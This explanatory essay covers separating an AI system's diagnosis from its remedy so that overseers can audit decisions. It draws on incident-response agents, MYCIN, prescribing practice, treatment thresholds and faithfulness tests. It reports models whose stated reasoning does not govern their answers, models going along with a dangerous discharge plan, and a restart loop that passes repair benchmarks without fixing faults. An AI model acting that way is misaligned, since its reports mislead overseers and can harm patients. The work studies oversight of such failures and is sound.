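# Separating Diagnosis from Remedy to Make AI Decisions Auditable

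## What it means to separate diagnosis from remedy

An AI system that separates diagnosis from remedy must state what it judges to be wrong before it chooses what to do about it, so that a person or a second AI system can review the diagnosis as well as the action. Versions of this design exist in medicine, computer system repair, and software that grades work or checks facts.

### One outage, handled twice

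Microsoft publishes a worked example for its Azure SRE (site reliability engineering) Agent, an AI agent that helps keep services in Microsoft's cloud running. At 3:47 a.m., an alert reports high memory use on a service named prod-api. The agent checks the monitoring data and finds that memory use has climbed to 94 percent over two hours. It finds no recent software releases, but retrieves a note that a restart cleared a similar alert in January. It posts a message recommending a restart, with those facts as evidence and two buttons, Approve and Deny. The engineer approves, memory use falls to 42 percent, and the agent marks the incident as resolved.

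Nothing in that message names a cause. The engineer has a symptom, a precedent and a proposed action, and must decide on those.

Now suppose the same agent had to add a line stating the cause before it could recommend anything, and it wrote that a nightly import job started at 1:30 and is loading its whole input file into memory, and that the file has grown too large for the server. (The import job is invented for illustration; Microsoft's example leaves the cause open.) The restart now looks much worse, because it will bring memory down by killing the import, which will start again tomorrow night. An engineer who reads that line would probably ask for a larger server or an import that reads the file in pieces. Microsoft notes that the same symptom might lead to a restart in one case and to more capacity in another.

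The monitoring data, the release history and the note from January make up the *case file*, the raw evidence available to the system. The line about the import job is the *diagnosis*, an explicit statement of what is wrong that the system commits to before it chooses an action. The *remedy* is the action it chooses in response, which may be a repair, a treatment, a ruling or a decision to wait. The *overseer* is whoever reviews the diagnosis, the remedy or both and can stop or correct them. In this example the overseer is the engineer on call, but it may also be another AI system.

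Whether the extra line is worth requiring depends on whether the diagnosis helps an overseer catch errors and whether it governs the remedy. If it governs the remedy, changing the line to blame a surge of visitors, while leaving the monitoring data alone, should change the recommendation. A diagnosis can help catch errors without governing the remedy. For example, an agent might recommend restarts out of something like habit and attach a diagnosis that has no effect on the choice. A careful engineer could still notice that a restart does nothing about an oversized file, but correcting the diagnosis would not change the agent's behaviour.

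### Right and wrong diagnoses, right and wrong remedies

An AI agent can diagnose a problem correctly and still fail to fix it, or fix it despite a wrong diagnosis. *SREGym* (Clark, Su and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 90 staged failures in live computer systems, asks an agent to submit a diagnosis in plain language and then repair the system, and scores each step separately. When Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, ran with the Sonnet 4.6 model and without added distractions, it got both right in 60.7 percent of runs. Subtracting that figure from the separate success rates for diagnosis and repair shows that the diagnosis was right but the repair failed in 11.9 percent of runs, and the repair worked despite a wrong diagnosis in 14.9 percent. Both were wrong in the remaining 12.5 percent. Judging the repair by the diagnosis would therefore have given the wrong result in more than a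 quarter of runs.

A "right" remedy here means one that deals with the fault rather than only silencing the alarm. Clark and colleagues point out that in ITBench, an earlier benchmark, a simple loop that keeps restarting software can pass 8 of 18 repair problems without fixing the defect. By that standard, restarting prod-api is the wrong remedy if the import job caused the fault, though an engineer might reasonably accept it as a stopgap until morning.

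The table takes the import job as the true cause and runs through the combinations.

| Combination | Diagnosis | Remedy | Overseer sees the remedy alone | Overseer sees both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | The import has outgrown the server | Larger server | A plausible request, with no sign of whether the agent understood the fault | The logs confirm the import, and the request fits it |
| Diagnosis right, remedy wrong | The import has outgrown the server | Restart | A routine action that worked last time | A mismatch, visible without opening the case file |
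| Diagnosis wrong, remedy right | A surge of visitors | Larger server | A plausible request | Traffic records contradict the diagnosis; the remedy may still stand |
| Both wrong | A slow memory leak in the web server | Restart | A routine action that worked last time | The two fit together; only the case file exposes the error |

If the agent states only the remedy, the overseer sees just two different requests across the four situations, one for a larger server and one for a restart. To object to either, the overseer has to work out the cause from the monitoring data, which amounts to redoing the agent's job. If the agent also states its diagnosis, the overseer can check the diagnosis against the case file (did an import start at 1:30, did traffic rise?) and the remedy against the diagnosis. The second check is easier because the overseer only needs to know enough to see that restarting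 a server does not shrink a file.

A wrong diagnosis will also pass this check if the remedy fits it. If the agent wrongly blames a memory leak and proposes a restart, the two are consistent, and a fluent sentence about leaks could leave the engineer more confident than the word "restart" alone would have. One of the SREGym problems simulates a disk that intermittently fails to return data. In every run of Claude Code and of Stratus, a specialist repair agent, the diagnosis blamed error handling inside the application, and no run proposed examining the disk. An overseer who thought to ask about the disk could have caught the mistake from the diagnosis, but the remark about error handling would have seemed reasonable to anyone else.

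A wrong diagnosis may cause harm later, even if the remedy works. Microsoft's agent consults its memory of past incidents, so a record that wrongly attributes the effects of an import job to visitors is likely to mislead the next investigation. But an overseer who spots the wrong diagnosis may block a remedy that would have worked.

### MYCIN and the reason on the prescription

The separation is much older than language models. In the 1970s, researchers at Stanford built MYCIN, a program that advised physicians on treating infections. Shortliffe's *Details of the Consultation System*, a chapter in the 1976 book on MYCIN, describes the single "goal rule" that controlled each consultation. The first half of the rule tested whether the patient had an organism that required treatment, and whether there might be others that the laboratory cultures had not revealed. MYCIN worked backwards through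 about 200 rules to find out, asking the physician for any data it lacked. It applied the second half, compiling a list of possible drugs and choosing the best, only if the answer was yes.

Before naming any drug, MYCIN printed what Shortliffe calls the Set of Indications, a list of the organisms on which it would base its advice. In one sample, the first organism might be either of two kinds of streptococcus and the second was pseudomonas. A separate procedure, written as ordinary code instead of rules, then looked up the drugs likely to work against each organism. For pseudomonas these included colistin, polymyxin and gentamicin, each with a 96 percent chance of being effective in laboratory tests on samples from Stanford's hospital, and carbenicillin, with a 65 percent chance. Gentamicin ranked first because the program's medical experts had rated it higher overall. Further rules checked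 the chosen drugs against the patient's age, allergies and other conditions.

Shortliffe wrote that the program "selects drugs only on the basis of the identity of offending organisms". If the organism were changed from pseudomonas to another, MYCIN would consult a different list of drugs. The diagnosis governed the remedy because the programmers had given the drug procedure no other way to find its candidates. But the screening rules show that, in any such system, other facts can also affect the remedy. A penicillin allergy, for example, should change the prescription even though it has no bearing on which bacterium is present.

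Separation also did not make the drug choice easy to follow. In *Details of the Revised Therapy Algorithm*, Clancey recounts that the original drug-selection code had grown too confusing to explain, and that the team started again. The new version ranked drugs for each organism, proposed small combinations, and tested each proposal for coverage, redundancy and danger to the patient. An overseer who accepts the list of organisms still needs some way to check the drugs chosen to treat them.

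Medicine has a simpler form of this idea for written prescriptions. In its *Recommendations to Enhance Accuracy of Prescription/Medication Order Writing*, NCC MERP, a US council on medication errors, asks prescribers to add a brief note of purpose, such as "for cough", unless they consider it inappropriate. The council describes the note as an extra safety check. For example, hydralazine lowers blood pressure and hydroxyzine relieves itching, but their names are easy to confuse. A pharmacist who reads "hydralazine, for itching" can query the order without seeing the patient's chart.

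Adoption of this advice has been slow. According to Garabedian, Wright and colleagues (2019), in *Comparison of a Prototype for Indications-Based Prescribing With 2 Commercial Prescribing Systems*, safety organisations had been giving it for nearly four decades, but obstacles included lack of time, awkward software, worries about confidentiality and doubt that the extra step was worth it. Schiff, Seoane-Vazquez and Wright (2016), in *Incorporating indications into medication ordering*, proposed adding the right indication, or reason for the drug, to the five traditional "rights" of patient, drug, dose, time and route. An expert panel went further and recommended that prescribing begin with the indication, as Kron, Myers and Volk (2018) report in *Incorporating medication indications into the prescribing process*. This is an attempt to make the reason shape the order, whereas a note added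 to a finished order gives the pharmacist something to check.

### Chain of thought, later explanations and plans

AI systems already produce some text that resembles a diagnosis. The closest example is *chain of thought*, the free-form reasoning that a language model generates before it answers. A model might mention the import job in one paragraph and a memory leak in another, then end with "restart" without settling on a cause. Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Chain*, observe that such text often contains redundant or stylistic material, which makes it hard to determine which parts influence the answer. A required diagnosis appears in a fixed place and makes a claim about the case that is either true or false, so an overseer knows what to check and what to overwrite. The model may still reason at length before it commits to a diagnosis.

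An explanation given after a choice comes too late to shape it, even if the explanation is accurate. When a physician asked why it had chosen chloramphenicol, Clancey's version of MYCIN could answer that the drug was a treatment of choice for the organism, the organism was sensitive to it, there were no contraindications, and the drug belonged to the combination that covered everything with the fewest drugs. These answers were trustworthy because the program assembled them from records it had kept while choosing. A language model asked the same question after its choice generates new text, and nothing in that process ensures that the text matches whatever produced the choice.

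A plan is a list of steps, and it can come before or after the diagnosis. *Autonomous incident response*, a guide to the incident agent that Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells, describes both kinds. The agent draws up an investigation plan, collects findings, determines a root cause and then offers to generate a mitigation plan. In a later description of the product, AWS lists the contents of a proposed action as the exact operation, the resource it will touch and the steps for undoing it. An overseer can judge from these whether the action is safe and reversible, but also needs to know the root cause to judge whether the action addresses the fault.

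### Faithfulness and mediators

*Faithfulness* is the degree to which a model's stated reasons are the ones that produce its output. Somov and colleagues contrast reasoning that causes a decision with reasoning that merely accompanies it. A *mediator* is an intermediate result through which the input is supposed to affect the output. The diagnosis is the mediator in this design, so the case file should shape the diagnosis, and the diagnosis should shape the remedy.

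A pharmacist who receives a slip with the diagnosis and nothing else about the illness has to choose a drug from that. A second pharmacist, who has already read the whole chart when the slip arrives, may follow the slip or ignore it and choose from the chart. Both methods will usually lead to the same drug, so the drug alone usually won't show which one the second pharmacist used. MYCIN's drug procedure resembles the first pharmacist. A language model that writes a diagnosis and then a remedy in one pass resembles the second, because it can still use the case file when it chooses the remedy.

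Agreement between a model's diagnosis and its remedy, or *self-consistency*, is weak evidence that the diagnosis determines the remedy, because both may come directly from the case file. A stronger test is to edit the diagnosis and check whether the remedy changes to match. When Somov and colleagues did this with twelve models, the decisions often failed to follow the edits. Making a model choose its remedy from the diagnosis alone, without the case file, would enforce the link, but every mistake in the diagnosis would then carry over into the remedy. Some of the SREGym agents recovered from a wrong diagnosis because they continued to monitor the system.

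### Where the design is in use

Commercial products have adopted this separation most visibly in incident response. In one AWS demonstration, the agent traces a burst of server errors to a specific code change that overloaded a database. It then suggests either adding database capacity or returning to the earlier code, which leaves the choice of remedy to the engineers. Atlassian, which makes workplace software, has outlined a system that ranks hypotheses about where a failure began and how it spread, according to InfoQ's *Atlassian Automates Root Cause Analysis by Correlating Metrics, Logs and Traces* (2026). Microsoft's audit log has a field for "the diagnosis or condition that led to the action", which is a looser requirement because a condition such as "memory at 94 percent" would satisfy it without a diagnosis.

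Some teams let an agent diagnose a problem and recommend a next step, but leave the decision to a person. *How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents* (Somarouthu, 2026) describes an alarm at 2:33 on a Sunday morning at Kiro, Amazon's AI coding service. Within 14 minutes the agent had posted a diagnosis, the hypotheses it had ruled out and a recommended next step, and the engineer on call decided what to do. *Can Claude Fix Itself?* (Palcuie, 2026), a talk on incident response at Anthropic, offers a reason to keep a person in that role. Palcuie praises the company's model, Claude, for reading logs but reports that it still struggles to tell causation from correlation when it looks for a root cause.

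Outside operations, the same structure appears in pipelines that make a model fill in a form before it decides, which Somov and colleagues call schema-guided reasoning. For example, a model grading chemistry answers marks each rubric item true or false before giving a score, and a model checking a claim first answers a set of smaller questions about it. Developers adopt these forms because they expect to inspect an entry, correct it and have the decision change accordingly.

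Garabedian and colleagues built a prototype prescribing tool and tested it with 32 prescribers. The user enters the indication or picks it from the patient's problem list, and the software sorts the possible drugs into suggested, alternative and not recommended, taking account of allergies and kidney function. Prescribers can also search for a drug by name, but the software then requires them to choose an indication for it. Either way, the order includes an indication, and a pharmacist reading it has no obvious way to tell whether the prescriber chose the drug or the indication first.

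## What the diagnosis should contain and when to commit to it

Suppose a doctor sees a patient with a fever and a stiff neck and estimates an 85 percent chance of viral meningitis, a 12 percent chance of bacterial meningitis and a 3 percent chance of anything else (the figures are invented). The doctor starts antibiotics at once because, although they do nothing against a virus, untreated bacterial meningitis can kill quickly. If the record lists only the most likely diagnosis, it will show "viral meningitis" beside an order for antibiotics. An overseer who checks the remedy against that diagnosis will wrongly call the treatment inconsistent. The overseer would probably approve withholding antibiotics, which would be more dangerous.

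### The treatment threshold

The best action is the one with the highest expected value. An action's expected value is the sum, over all possible conditions, of the probability of each condition times the value of the action's outcome under it. The most likely condition is weighted by its probability like any other, so an unlikely condition can determine which action is best if the choice of action makes a large enough difference to the patients who have it.

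When the choice is whether to give one treatment for one disease, the comparison reduces to a single number, which the physicians Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer derived in 1975. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) sets out the steps. The choice has four possible outcomes, and the table gives each an invented value out of 100.

| | Patient has bacterial meningitis | Patient does not |
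|---|---|---|
| Antibiotics | 80 | 99 |
| No antibiotics | 31 | 100 |

For a patient with the disease, treatment adds 80 − 31 = 49 points, the benefit B. For a patient without it, treatment costs 100 − 99 = 1 point, the harm H. If p is the probability of disease, treating has the higher expected value when

p × B > (1 − p) × H,

which rearranges to

p > H / (H + B).

The threshold here is 1 / (1 + 49), or 2 percent. At a probability of 12 percent, giving antibiotics has an expected value of 96.7 and withholding them 91.7, so the doctor was right by a wide margin.

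Acting on the more likely of two labels means using a threshold of 50 percent. *Regret in Treatment Choice when Welfare Varies with an Uncertain Event* (2025) describes this as a common recommendation that is well motivated when the two kinds of mistake are equally harmful. In medicine, one is usually worse than the other. The paper cites a guideline from the National Comprehensive Cancer Network, a US alliance of cancer centres, that recommends annual surveillance for healthy women whose predicted risk of breast cancer is below 1.7 percent and some form of preventive treatment for those above it. A diagnosis that recorded only the more likely label would be "no cancer expected" for almost every woman just above that threshold.

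Djulbegovic and colleagues point out that the formula assumes the probability of disease and the values of the outcomes are independent. This assumption fails when the event that defines the disease is also the one the treatment should prevent, as with a second blood clot in a patient who has already had one. Including the clot in both the probability and the values counts it twice. For such cases, they take the underlying condition as certain and recommend treatment if the risk of the event without treatment exceeds the harm of treatment divided by the fraction of events that treatment prevents. A record should therefore make clear whether its probability refers to a present condition ("the import job is the cause") or a future event ("the server will crash within the hour"), because the two call for different rules.

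### The fields of a usable diagnosis

The diagnosis should state a probability and the stakes, because the threshold depends on both. It should also give the evidence behind the probability and what could still change it, so that an overseer can check it. Finally, it should say how fast the harm is growing, so that the overseer can judge whether there is time to find out more. The table fills in these fields for the meningitis patient and the prod-api outage, again with invented entries.

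| Field | Meningitis | prod-api |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates with probabilities | Viral 85%, bacterial 12%, other 3% | Import too big for the server 65%, surge of visitors 15%, memory leak 10%, other 10% |
| Evidence for and against, quoted from the case file | For bacterial: "neck stiff since this morning". Against: "alert, talking normally" | For the import: "job started 01:30". Against: "same job yesterday, no alert" |
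| Missing information | Spinal fluid result, due in two hours | Size of tonight's input file |
| Urgency | Harm may grow within hours | Memory at 94%, failure likely within half an hour |
| Stakes, or the rule that links diagnosis to action | A missed bacterial case costs 49 times as much as needless antibiotics, so treat above 2% | An outage costs more than a repeated import, so restart now and fix the cause later |

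An overseer can now disagree with one entry at a time. One colleague might think the chance of bacterial meningitis is 1 percent, and another might think antibiotics do more harm than the record's estimate. Different facts would settle these objections. The list includes an entry for "other" because the true cause may not be among the named candidates. In the SREGym disk problem, both agents always blamed the application. If they had given 10 percent to "other", someone would at least have had a reason to ask what else could fail.

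When a system leaves out how serious each possible error would be, its recommendations still imply a judgment about it. In *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*, Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026) asked 18 configurations of GPT, Claude and DeepSeek models for the chance that a patient needed emergency care and, in a separate query, for a recommendation. They then calculated which relative weighting of missed emergencies and needless referrals best explained the recommendations. When no priorities were stated, this weighting varied widely between models and changed with the amount of reasoning.

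In the same study, researchers re-examined ChatGPT Health, a consumer service that had caught only about 48 percent of emergencies in an earlier test. GPT-5-mini, the model reportedly behind it, was good at ranking patients by risk. When the researchers told the model that a missed emergency was five or ten times as bad as a needless referral, it caught roughly 50 percent more emergencies, with no increase in needless referrals. A ratio of ten to one means referring anyone whose risk exceeds about 1 in 11. The researchers could not reproduce the product, and the service caught fewer emergencies than its referral threshold alone would explain. Still, much of what looked like poor medical knowledge was probably an unstated preference for avoiding referrals.

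Smaller models often fail to apply the stakes they are given. *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues, 2026) tested six models with 2 to 12 billion parameters on yes-or-no decisions. The costs of both errors were explicit, so each stated probability implied exactly one correct action. When the models answered without working through the calculation, between a quarter and a half of their decisions contradicted their own probabilities. The probabilities also changed once the costs appeared, although the evidence had not, which is a reason to collect them before the model sees the stakes. *Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models* (Liu, Ding and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap in four older models. The researchers could read the patient's risk of diabetes and the direction of the costs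 from the models' internal activity, yet the output responded correctly to larger costs on both sides in only 2 of 12 combinations of model and wording. Where a model cannot apply the decision rule reliably, a controller written in ordinary code can apply it to the stated probabilities.

The probabilities that strong models state deserve some trust, but they need correction. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) collected 16 kinds of response to each of 500 cases in three settings (kidney disease screening, a game of hidden roles, and forecasts of social science experiments). They tested whether a single inferred number per case, interpreted as the model's degree of belief, could predict responses they had held back. The number did predict the responses of highly capable models, and the probabilities those models stated were fairly good measures of it. Weaker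 models were much less predictable. However, a number that predicts a model's behaviour can still be wrong about the world. In the triage study, most models ranked patients well but had poorly calibrated probabilities, so conditions rated at 12 percent did not turn up about 12 percent of the time. Yamin and Kelly's team suggest choosing the cutoff from a sample of cases that local clinicians have reviewed, so that the action taken when a particular model says "12 percent" suits how often the condition is actually present.

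Missing information needs its own field because a diagnosis can fit every known fact and still be premature. *Towards Reliable Medical LLMs* (Ren, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a patient who reports stomach pain, nausea and a slight fever. An overconfident model diagnoses appendicitis with 98 percent confidence before the patient has mentioned watery diarrhoea. A better model asks about diarrhoea, and then whether anyone else has fallen ill, before diagnosing gastroenteritis. The paper's method, MedConf, retrieves a reference description of the proposed disease and sorts its expected findings into those the patient has, those nobody has mentioned and those the patient's account contradicts. It then combines the three groups into a confidence score. In tests that revealed between 1 and 100 percent of each case, MedConf separated right diagnoses from wrong ones better than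 27 other methods on all three datasets.

However, an empty field won't make a model detect the gap. Yamin, Fernandes and their co-authors replaced a cost needed for the decision with an irrelevant sentence. When answering directly, untrained models identified what was missing in only 11 to 43 percent of cases. Training on examples that named the missing cost raised this to between 85 and 99.7 percent.

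A case in *Quantifying and Mitigating Premature Closure in Frontier LLMs* (Handler, Bedi and Shah, 2026) shows why a diagnosis needs an urgency field. The prompt described a five-year-old with fever, three days of sharp pain in the lower right abdomen and several classic signs of appendicitis, and asked for discharge notes with oral antibiotics and a follow-up visit in the morning. Grok 3 and Claude Opus 4.7 went along with this dangerous plan, in some responses while correctly naming appendicitis as the leading diagnosis. An urgency field reading "needs a surgeon today" would contradict the discharge note, and a reviewer with little medical training could catch that.

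### Free text, fixed lists and typed fields

A free-text box is the easiest format to add, but people often leave it blank. Garada, McLachlan and colleagues (2017), in *What do Australian consumers, pharmacists and prescribers think about documenting indications*, note that the medication chart in Australian public hospitals has a space for the indication, but compliance is only 8.9 percent. Software can require an AI agent to fill in the box before continuing, but it cannot easily check whether the entry is useful.

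The 34 people Garada and colleagues interviewed also wanted different things from the reason written on a prescription. Most patients preferred "to lower blood pressure" over "for hypertension". Pharmacists wanted "urinary tract infection" instead of "infection", so that patients would be less likely to use an old antibiotic prescription for a cough. Prescribers expected difficulty choosing one exact reason for a drug with several uses. An AI agent's free-text diagnosis raises the same questions of wording and detail, and two agents may describe the same fault in such different words that no program will match them.

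A fixed list solves the matching problem and lets a manager count how often each diagnosis occurs, but it works poorly when the right diagnosis isn't on it. Handler and colleagues removed the correct answer from 250 questions in MedQA, a set based on US medical licensing exams, and told five models that they could abstain if no option was appropriate. The models still picked a wrong answer in 55 to 81 percent of cases. A prompt that urged caution cut the average from about 70 percent to 48 percent. A list therefore needs a "none of these" option, but models use it far too rarely. The labels on a list also have some influence. In a control experiment in *Do LLMs Value the Right Evidence?* (Feng, Lu and colleagues, 2026), reassigning the letters A to J among ten candidate diagnoses, without changing the diagnoses or their order, changed between 9.7 and 28.8 percent of final outcomes.

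Typed fields sit between these formats and are the best default of the three for an AI system. Each field accepts one kind of content, such as a number for the probability, an exact quotation with its location for the evidence, or a level from a short scale for the urgency. The name of a candidate diagnosis can stay in free text, or pair a code with a sentence of explanation. A program can then check that the probabilities add up to 100, that the quoted words occur in the case file, and that the action falls on the correct side of the threshold. It can't check that 12 percent is the right number, and a precise figure in a tidy form may look better founded than it is. Typed fields also take more effort to fill in, but this matters much less for a language model than for a busy prescriber.

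### Acting before the diagnosis is firm

Requiring a diagnosis before any remedy would do harm if it made the doctor wait for the spinal fluid result. In *The threshold approach to clinical decision making*, Pauker and Kassirer (1980) added testing as a third option to the earlier formula. They derived two thresholds for the probability of disease from the test's reliability and risks and the treatment's benefits and harms. Below the lower threshold, the doctor should neither test nor treat. Between the two, the doctor should test and base treatment on the result. Above the upper one, the doctor should treat without testing, because the test is no longer worth its risk. Waiting for a test result can also do harm, so the faster a disease progresses, the sooner treatment should begin.

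Hospitals deliberately accept false alarms in their protocols for stroke, sepsis and acute heart attacks, as the triage study notes, so staff begin to act on a suspicion. An engineer who restarts prod-api at 94 percent memory before the cause is known is doing much the same.

The design can accommodate treatment before the cause is known if "diagnosis" means the whole record and not a single firm label. "Undetermined, 12 percent bacterial, treating because the threshold is 2 percent" states what is known about the illness in a form an overseer can check. MYCIN's list of organisms allowed for similar doubt when it gave one as either of two kinds of streptococcus. The entry should also name the finding that would end or change the treatment, such as a clear spinal fluid result, or the provisional treatment may continue by default. If the form allows only one label, the doctor is under pressure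 to write "bacterial meningitis" to justify the antibiotics, and the next person to read the chart will mistake a 12 percent suspicion for an established fact.

### Committing too early and too late

*Anchoring* is the tendency to hold on to a first judgement when later evidence should change it. A system that must name a cause after the first few facts may interpret all later evidence to fit that cause. Waiting avoids this problem but delays the remedy, and a system that never commits to a diagnosis gives the overseer nothing to review.

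Language models have a strong tendency to commit early, especially when nothing in the case sounds alarming. Handler and colleagues measured how often models gave specific guidance when they should have asked for more information, expressed uncertainty or sent the patient to a doctor. The five models did this on 73 to 96 percent of questions that lacked needed context but contained no danger signs, and on 5 to 36 percent of questions that lacked context but sounded urgent. AI judges did the scoring, so the exact figures could be off, but the difference is large. The models seem to react much more to signs of danger than to gaps in the evidence.

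In a September 2026 study, Feng and colleagues measured when models commit to a diagnosis. They divided 1,050 published case reports, covering 24 disease systems, into single observations, about 26 per case. A model saw ten candidate diagnoses and then one observation per turn. After each observation, it could wait or submit a final diagnosis. The researchers told it to answer as soon as the evidence ruled out every other candidate. For each case they had marked the *sufficiency boundary*, the earliest observation at which that was true, and had kept only cases in which three AI models independently chose the same observation. Reviewers with medical backgrounds checked a sample of 200 and rated 94 percent as accurate. The researchers call a mismatch between the boundary and when the model submits *evidence-value misalignment*.

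None of the nine open-weight models submitted exactly at the boundary in more than 46 percent of cases. Qwen3-8B, the smallest, submitted too early in 99.1 percent. Kimi-K2.5 did so in only 15.8 percent, but the two Kimi models and DeepSeek-V4-Flash gave no answer in roughly a third of cases, even after seeing all the evidence. Turning on a reasoning mode made the results worse. All seven models tested with it submitted too early in at least 94 percent of cases, and the accuracy of DeepSeek-V4-Flash's submitted answers fell from 70.5 to 28.5 percent. Builders should test whether longer reasoning reduces early submission before relying on it.

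Among cases still open at the boundary, the models gave the correct diagnosis an average probability of 0.70 to 0.86, so lack of medical knowledge was not the main problem. To measure how much stopping early reduced accuracy, the researchers reran the cases in which a model had submitted too soon and blocked any submission before the boundary. Accuracy on those cases rose by 30 to 48 percentage points, while only 2 to 6 percent went from right to wrong. Blocking early submissions this way isn't a usable safeguard, because it relies on knowing the boundary in advance.

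The study also has evidence on anchoring. Shuffling the observations before the boundary changed the final outcome in 29 to 53 percent of cases, but much of that may be because a model that stops after, say, five observations sees a different five when the order changes. Among pairs of runs that both reached the boundary, and so had the same evidence, outcomes differed in 4 to 21 percent of cases, although the models' probabilities were nearly the same. This lower range better measures how order affects the decision.

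Misleading evidence had a more lasting effect. In one case, the correct diagnosis was a fungus ball in the middle ear, and the researchers inserted a test result suggesting trapped fluid. Across 318 such cases, strong misleading evidence near the start lowered accuracy by up to 26.7 points compared with a weaker version. The effect persisted after all the original evidence had arrived, including the observation that settled the diagnosis.

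### Proposing a diagnosis and submitting it

Feng and colleagues' own remedy separates forming a diagnosis from submitting it. Their system, EVD-Harness, runs an unmodified model inside a set of checks. The model first proposes a diagnosis or waits. If it proposes one, a second call to the same model, in a fresh context, reviews the proposal against the patient's evidence. This reviewer must explain which findings favour the diagnosis over its rivals, name any gap that could change the choice, and quote the patient record. Code verifies that each quotation matches the record exactly. The controller submits the diagnosis only if the reviewer accepts it, reports no remaining gap and supplies valid quotations. Otherwise, the system waits for the next observation. Both calls can also consult a collection of findings, drawn from other case reports, that distinguish easily confused diseases.

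The table gives results without and with the harness, as percentages of all cases.

| Model | Correct | Submitted too early | Never answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 60.9 → 75.6 | 50.2 → 14.9 | 2.7 → 2.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 42.9 → 68.4 | 22.3 → 17.8 | 39.3 → 1.3 |
| Qwen3-32B | 50.9 → 62.9 | 36.0 → 14.4 | 16.4 → 6.0 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 60.2 → 78.0 | 49.6 → 20.4 | 5.3 → 2.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 34.2 → 85.3 | 11.3 → 10.9 | 59.8 → 8.4 |

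The separate review accounts for only part of this gain. On a sample of 200 cases, removing the reviewer lowered accuracy by 3.5 to 9 points, and removing the reference collection lowered it by 9 to 14.5 points. Claude Opus 4.8 still reached 75 percent with both removed, so most of its gain must have come from the rest of the harness. This may be partly because the harness shows the model at most its last two actions, a limit the researchers set so that a long run of waiting wouldn't encourage more waiting. The review had a clearer effect on early submissions, which rose for all five models when it was removed.

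A builder should be cautious about applying the sufficiency boundary to real work. The cases come from published reports, which do not reflect the mix of diseases in ordinary practice, and the models could not ask questions or order tests. Waiting also had no consequences. On average the boundary fell at observation 21 of 26, and a doctor who withheld antibiotics until the evidence had excluded every rival to bacterial meningitis would often treat the patient far too late. The boundary is a reasonable point to close the diagnosis and stop looking for alternatives, but the treatment threshold determines when to act, and it may be reached many observations earlier. A system can use both if it may start a remedy while the diagnosis is open, must revise the record as evidence arrives, and must pass a check like the harness's before it marks any diagnosis as final.

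## Testing whether the stated diagnosis governs the action

A diagnosis can quote the case file accurately and state a sensible probability without fully determining the remedy, because the model may base its choice partly or entirely on the case file. *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?* (2026) defines the two extremes: step-by-step reasoning, where the answer depends only on the intermediate step, and skip-step reasoning, where it depends only on the original question. The *intervention test* distinguishes them by editing the diagnosis alone, which changes the remedy only under step-by-step reasoning.

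### Editing the middle step

In March 2026, Somov and colleagues published a version of this test that a program can score, with no need to judge whether an answer is reasonable. It works as follows:

1. Choose tasks in which a fixed function turns the intermediate structure into the answer. In the chemistry task, for example, the grade is the number of rubric items marked true.
2. Give the model an input, ask for both the structure and the answer, and record them.
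3. Edit the structure and leave the input alone. If the model's structure was wrong, replace it with the right one (a correction). If it was right, change it so that it implies a different answer (a corruption).
4. Show the model the original input again, with the edited structure as the opening of its own reply, and let it write only the answer.
5. Apply the fixed function to the edited structure and check whether the model's new answer matches.

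One chemistry question asked why each electron removed from silicon takes more energy than the last. The model Qwen-3 8B read a student's answer, marked seven of eight rubric items true and gave a grade of 7. When the researchers switched one of those items to false, the model gave a 6, as it should. For a weaker student, the same model marked four items true but gave a 6, so its grade didn't match its rubric, although the paper describes that rubric as supporting a 6. When given the correct rubric, which had two true items, the model gave a 2.

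In a code example, changing the trace can show whether a model gets its answer from the trace or from the code. A short function adds 1 to its input and doubles the result. For an input of 3, the correct trace records an intermediate value of 4, and the output is 8. If the researchers change the 4 to a 7, a model that works from the trace should answer 14, while one that works from the code will still answer 8.

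### The self-consistency score, the strong score and the gap

Let m be the structure the model wrote, y its answer, and C the fixed function. Let m* be the edited structure and y* the answer the model gives after the edit. Over N cases:

Self-consistency = (number of cases where C(m) = y) / N

Strong score = (number of cases where C(m) = y and C(m*) = y*) / N

Faithfulness gap = self-consistency − strong score

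Suppose that in ten hypothetical cases, the model's original answer fits its own structure in eight, and in five of those eight the model also follows the edit. Self-consistency is then 0.8, the strong score is 0.5, and the gap is 0.3. If the model follows the edit in one of the two cases where its original answer didn't fit, that case counts towards neither score.

The gap can make a poor model look good, because it can never be larger than the self-consistency score. On one task that required checking statements against tables, Gemma-2 2B scored 0.04 before editing and 0.02 after. The gap is only 2 points, but half of the consistent cases failed after editing. Dividing the strong score by self-consistency avoids this problem. In the invented example, this ratio is 5/8, meaning that 62.5 percent of the cases that looked sound still passed after the edit. A builder should report this ratio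 beside the gap.

### Results for twelve models

Somov and colleagues tested twelve models on four benchmarks. The table shows the average gap across all twelve and, for the two largest models, the self-consistency score followed by the strong score. The paper's summary reports the three large gaps as about 18 to 23 points, but averaging its full results gives slightly higher figures for two of them.

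| Task | What the model writes first | Average gap | Llama-3.1 70B | Qwen3-235B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grading chemistry answers | True/false rubric | 18 points | 0.70 → 0.64 | 0.83 → 0.70 |
| Checking factual claims | Yes/no answers to smaller questions | 24 points | 0.81 → 0.59 | 0.45 → 0.10 |
| Checking statements against tables | A query to run on the table | 7 points | 0.47 → 0.35 | 0.66 → 0.56 |
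| Predicting what code returns | A line-by-line trace | 24 points | 0.60 → 0.43 | 0.74 → 0.16 |

The largest model had the worst result on code. Before any edits, its answers matched its traces more often than any other model's did, so an engineer reading the traces would have had good reason to think the model was using them. After the edits, its answers no longer matched the traces in nearly four in five of those cases.

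This is probably because a capable model can solve the task without its own intermediate step. It can compute the output of a short function directly from the code. Similarly, in fact-checking, the models reached the right verdict 82 percent of the time on average without a checklist. In chemistry grading, however, a model has little besides the rubric to base its grade on, and the strongest models reduced the gap to between 6 and 13 points. These results suggest that a better model will follow its diagnosis more closely only when it needs the diagnosis.

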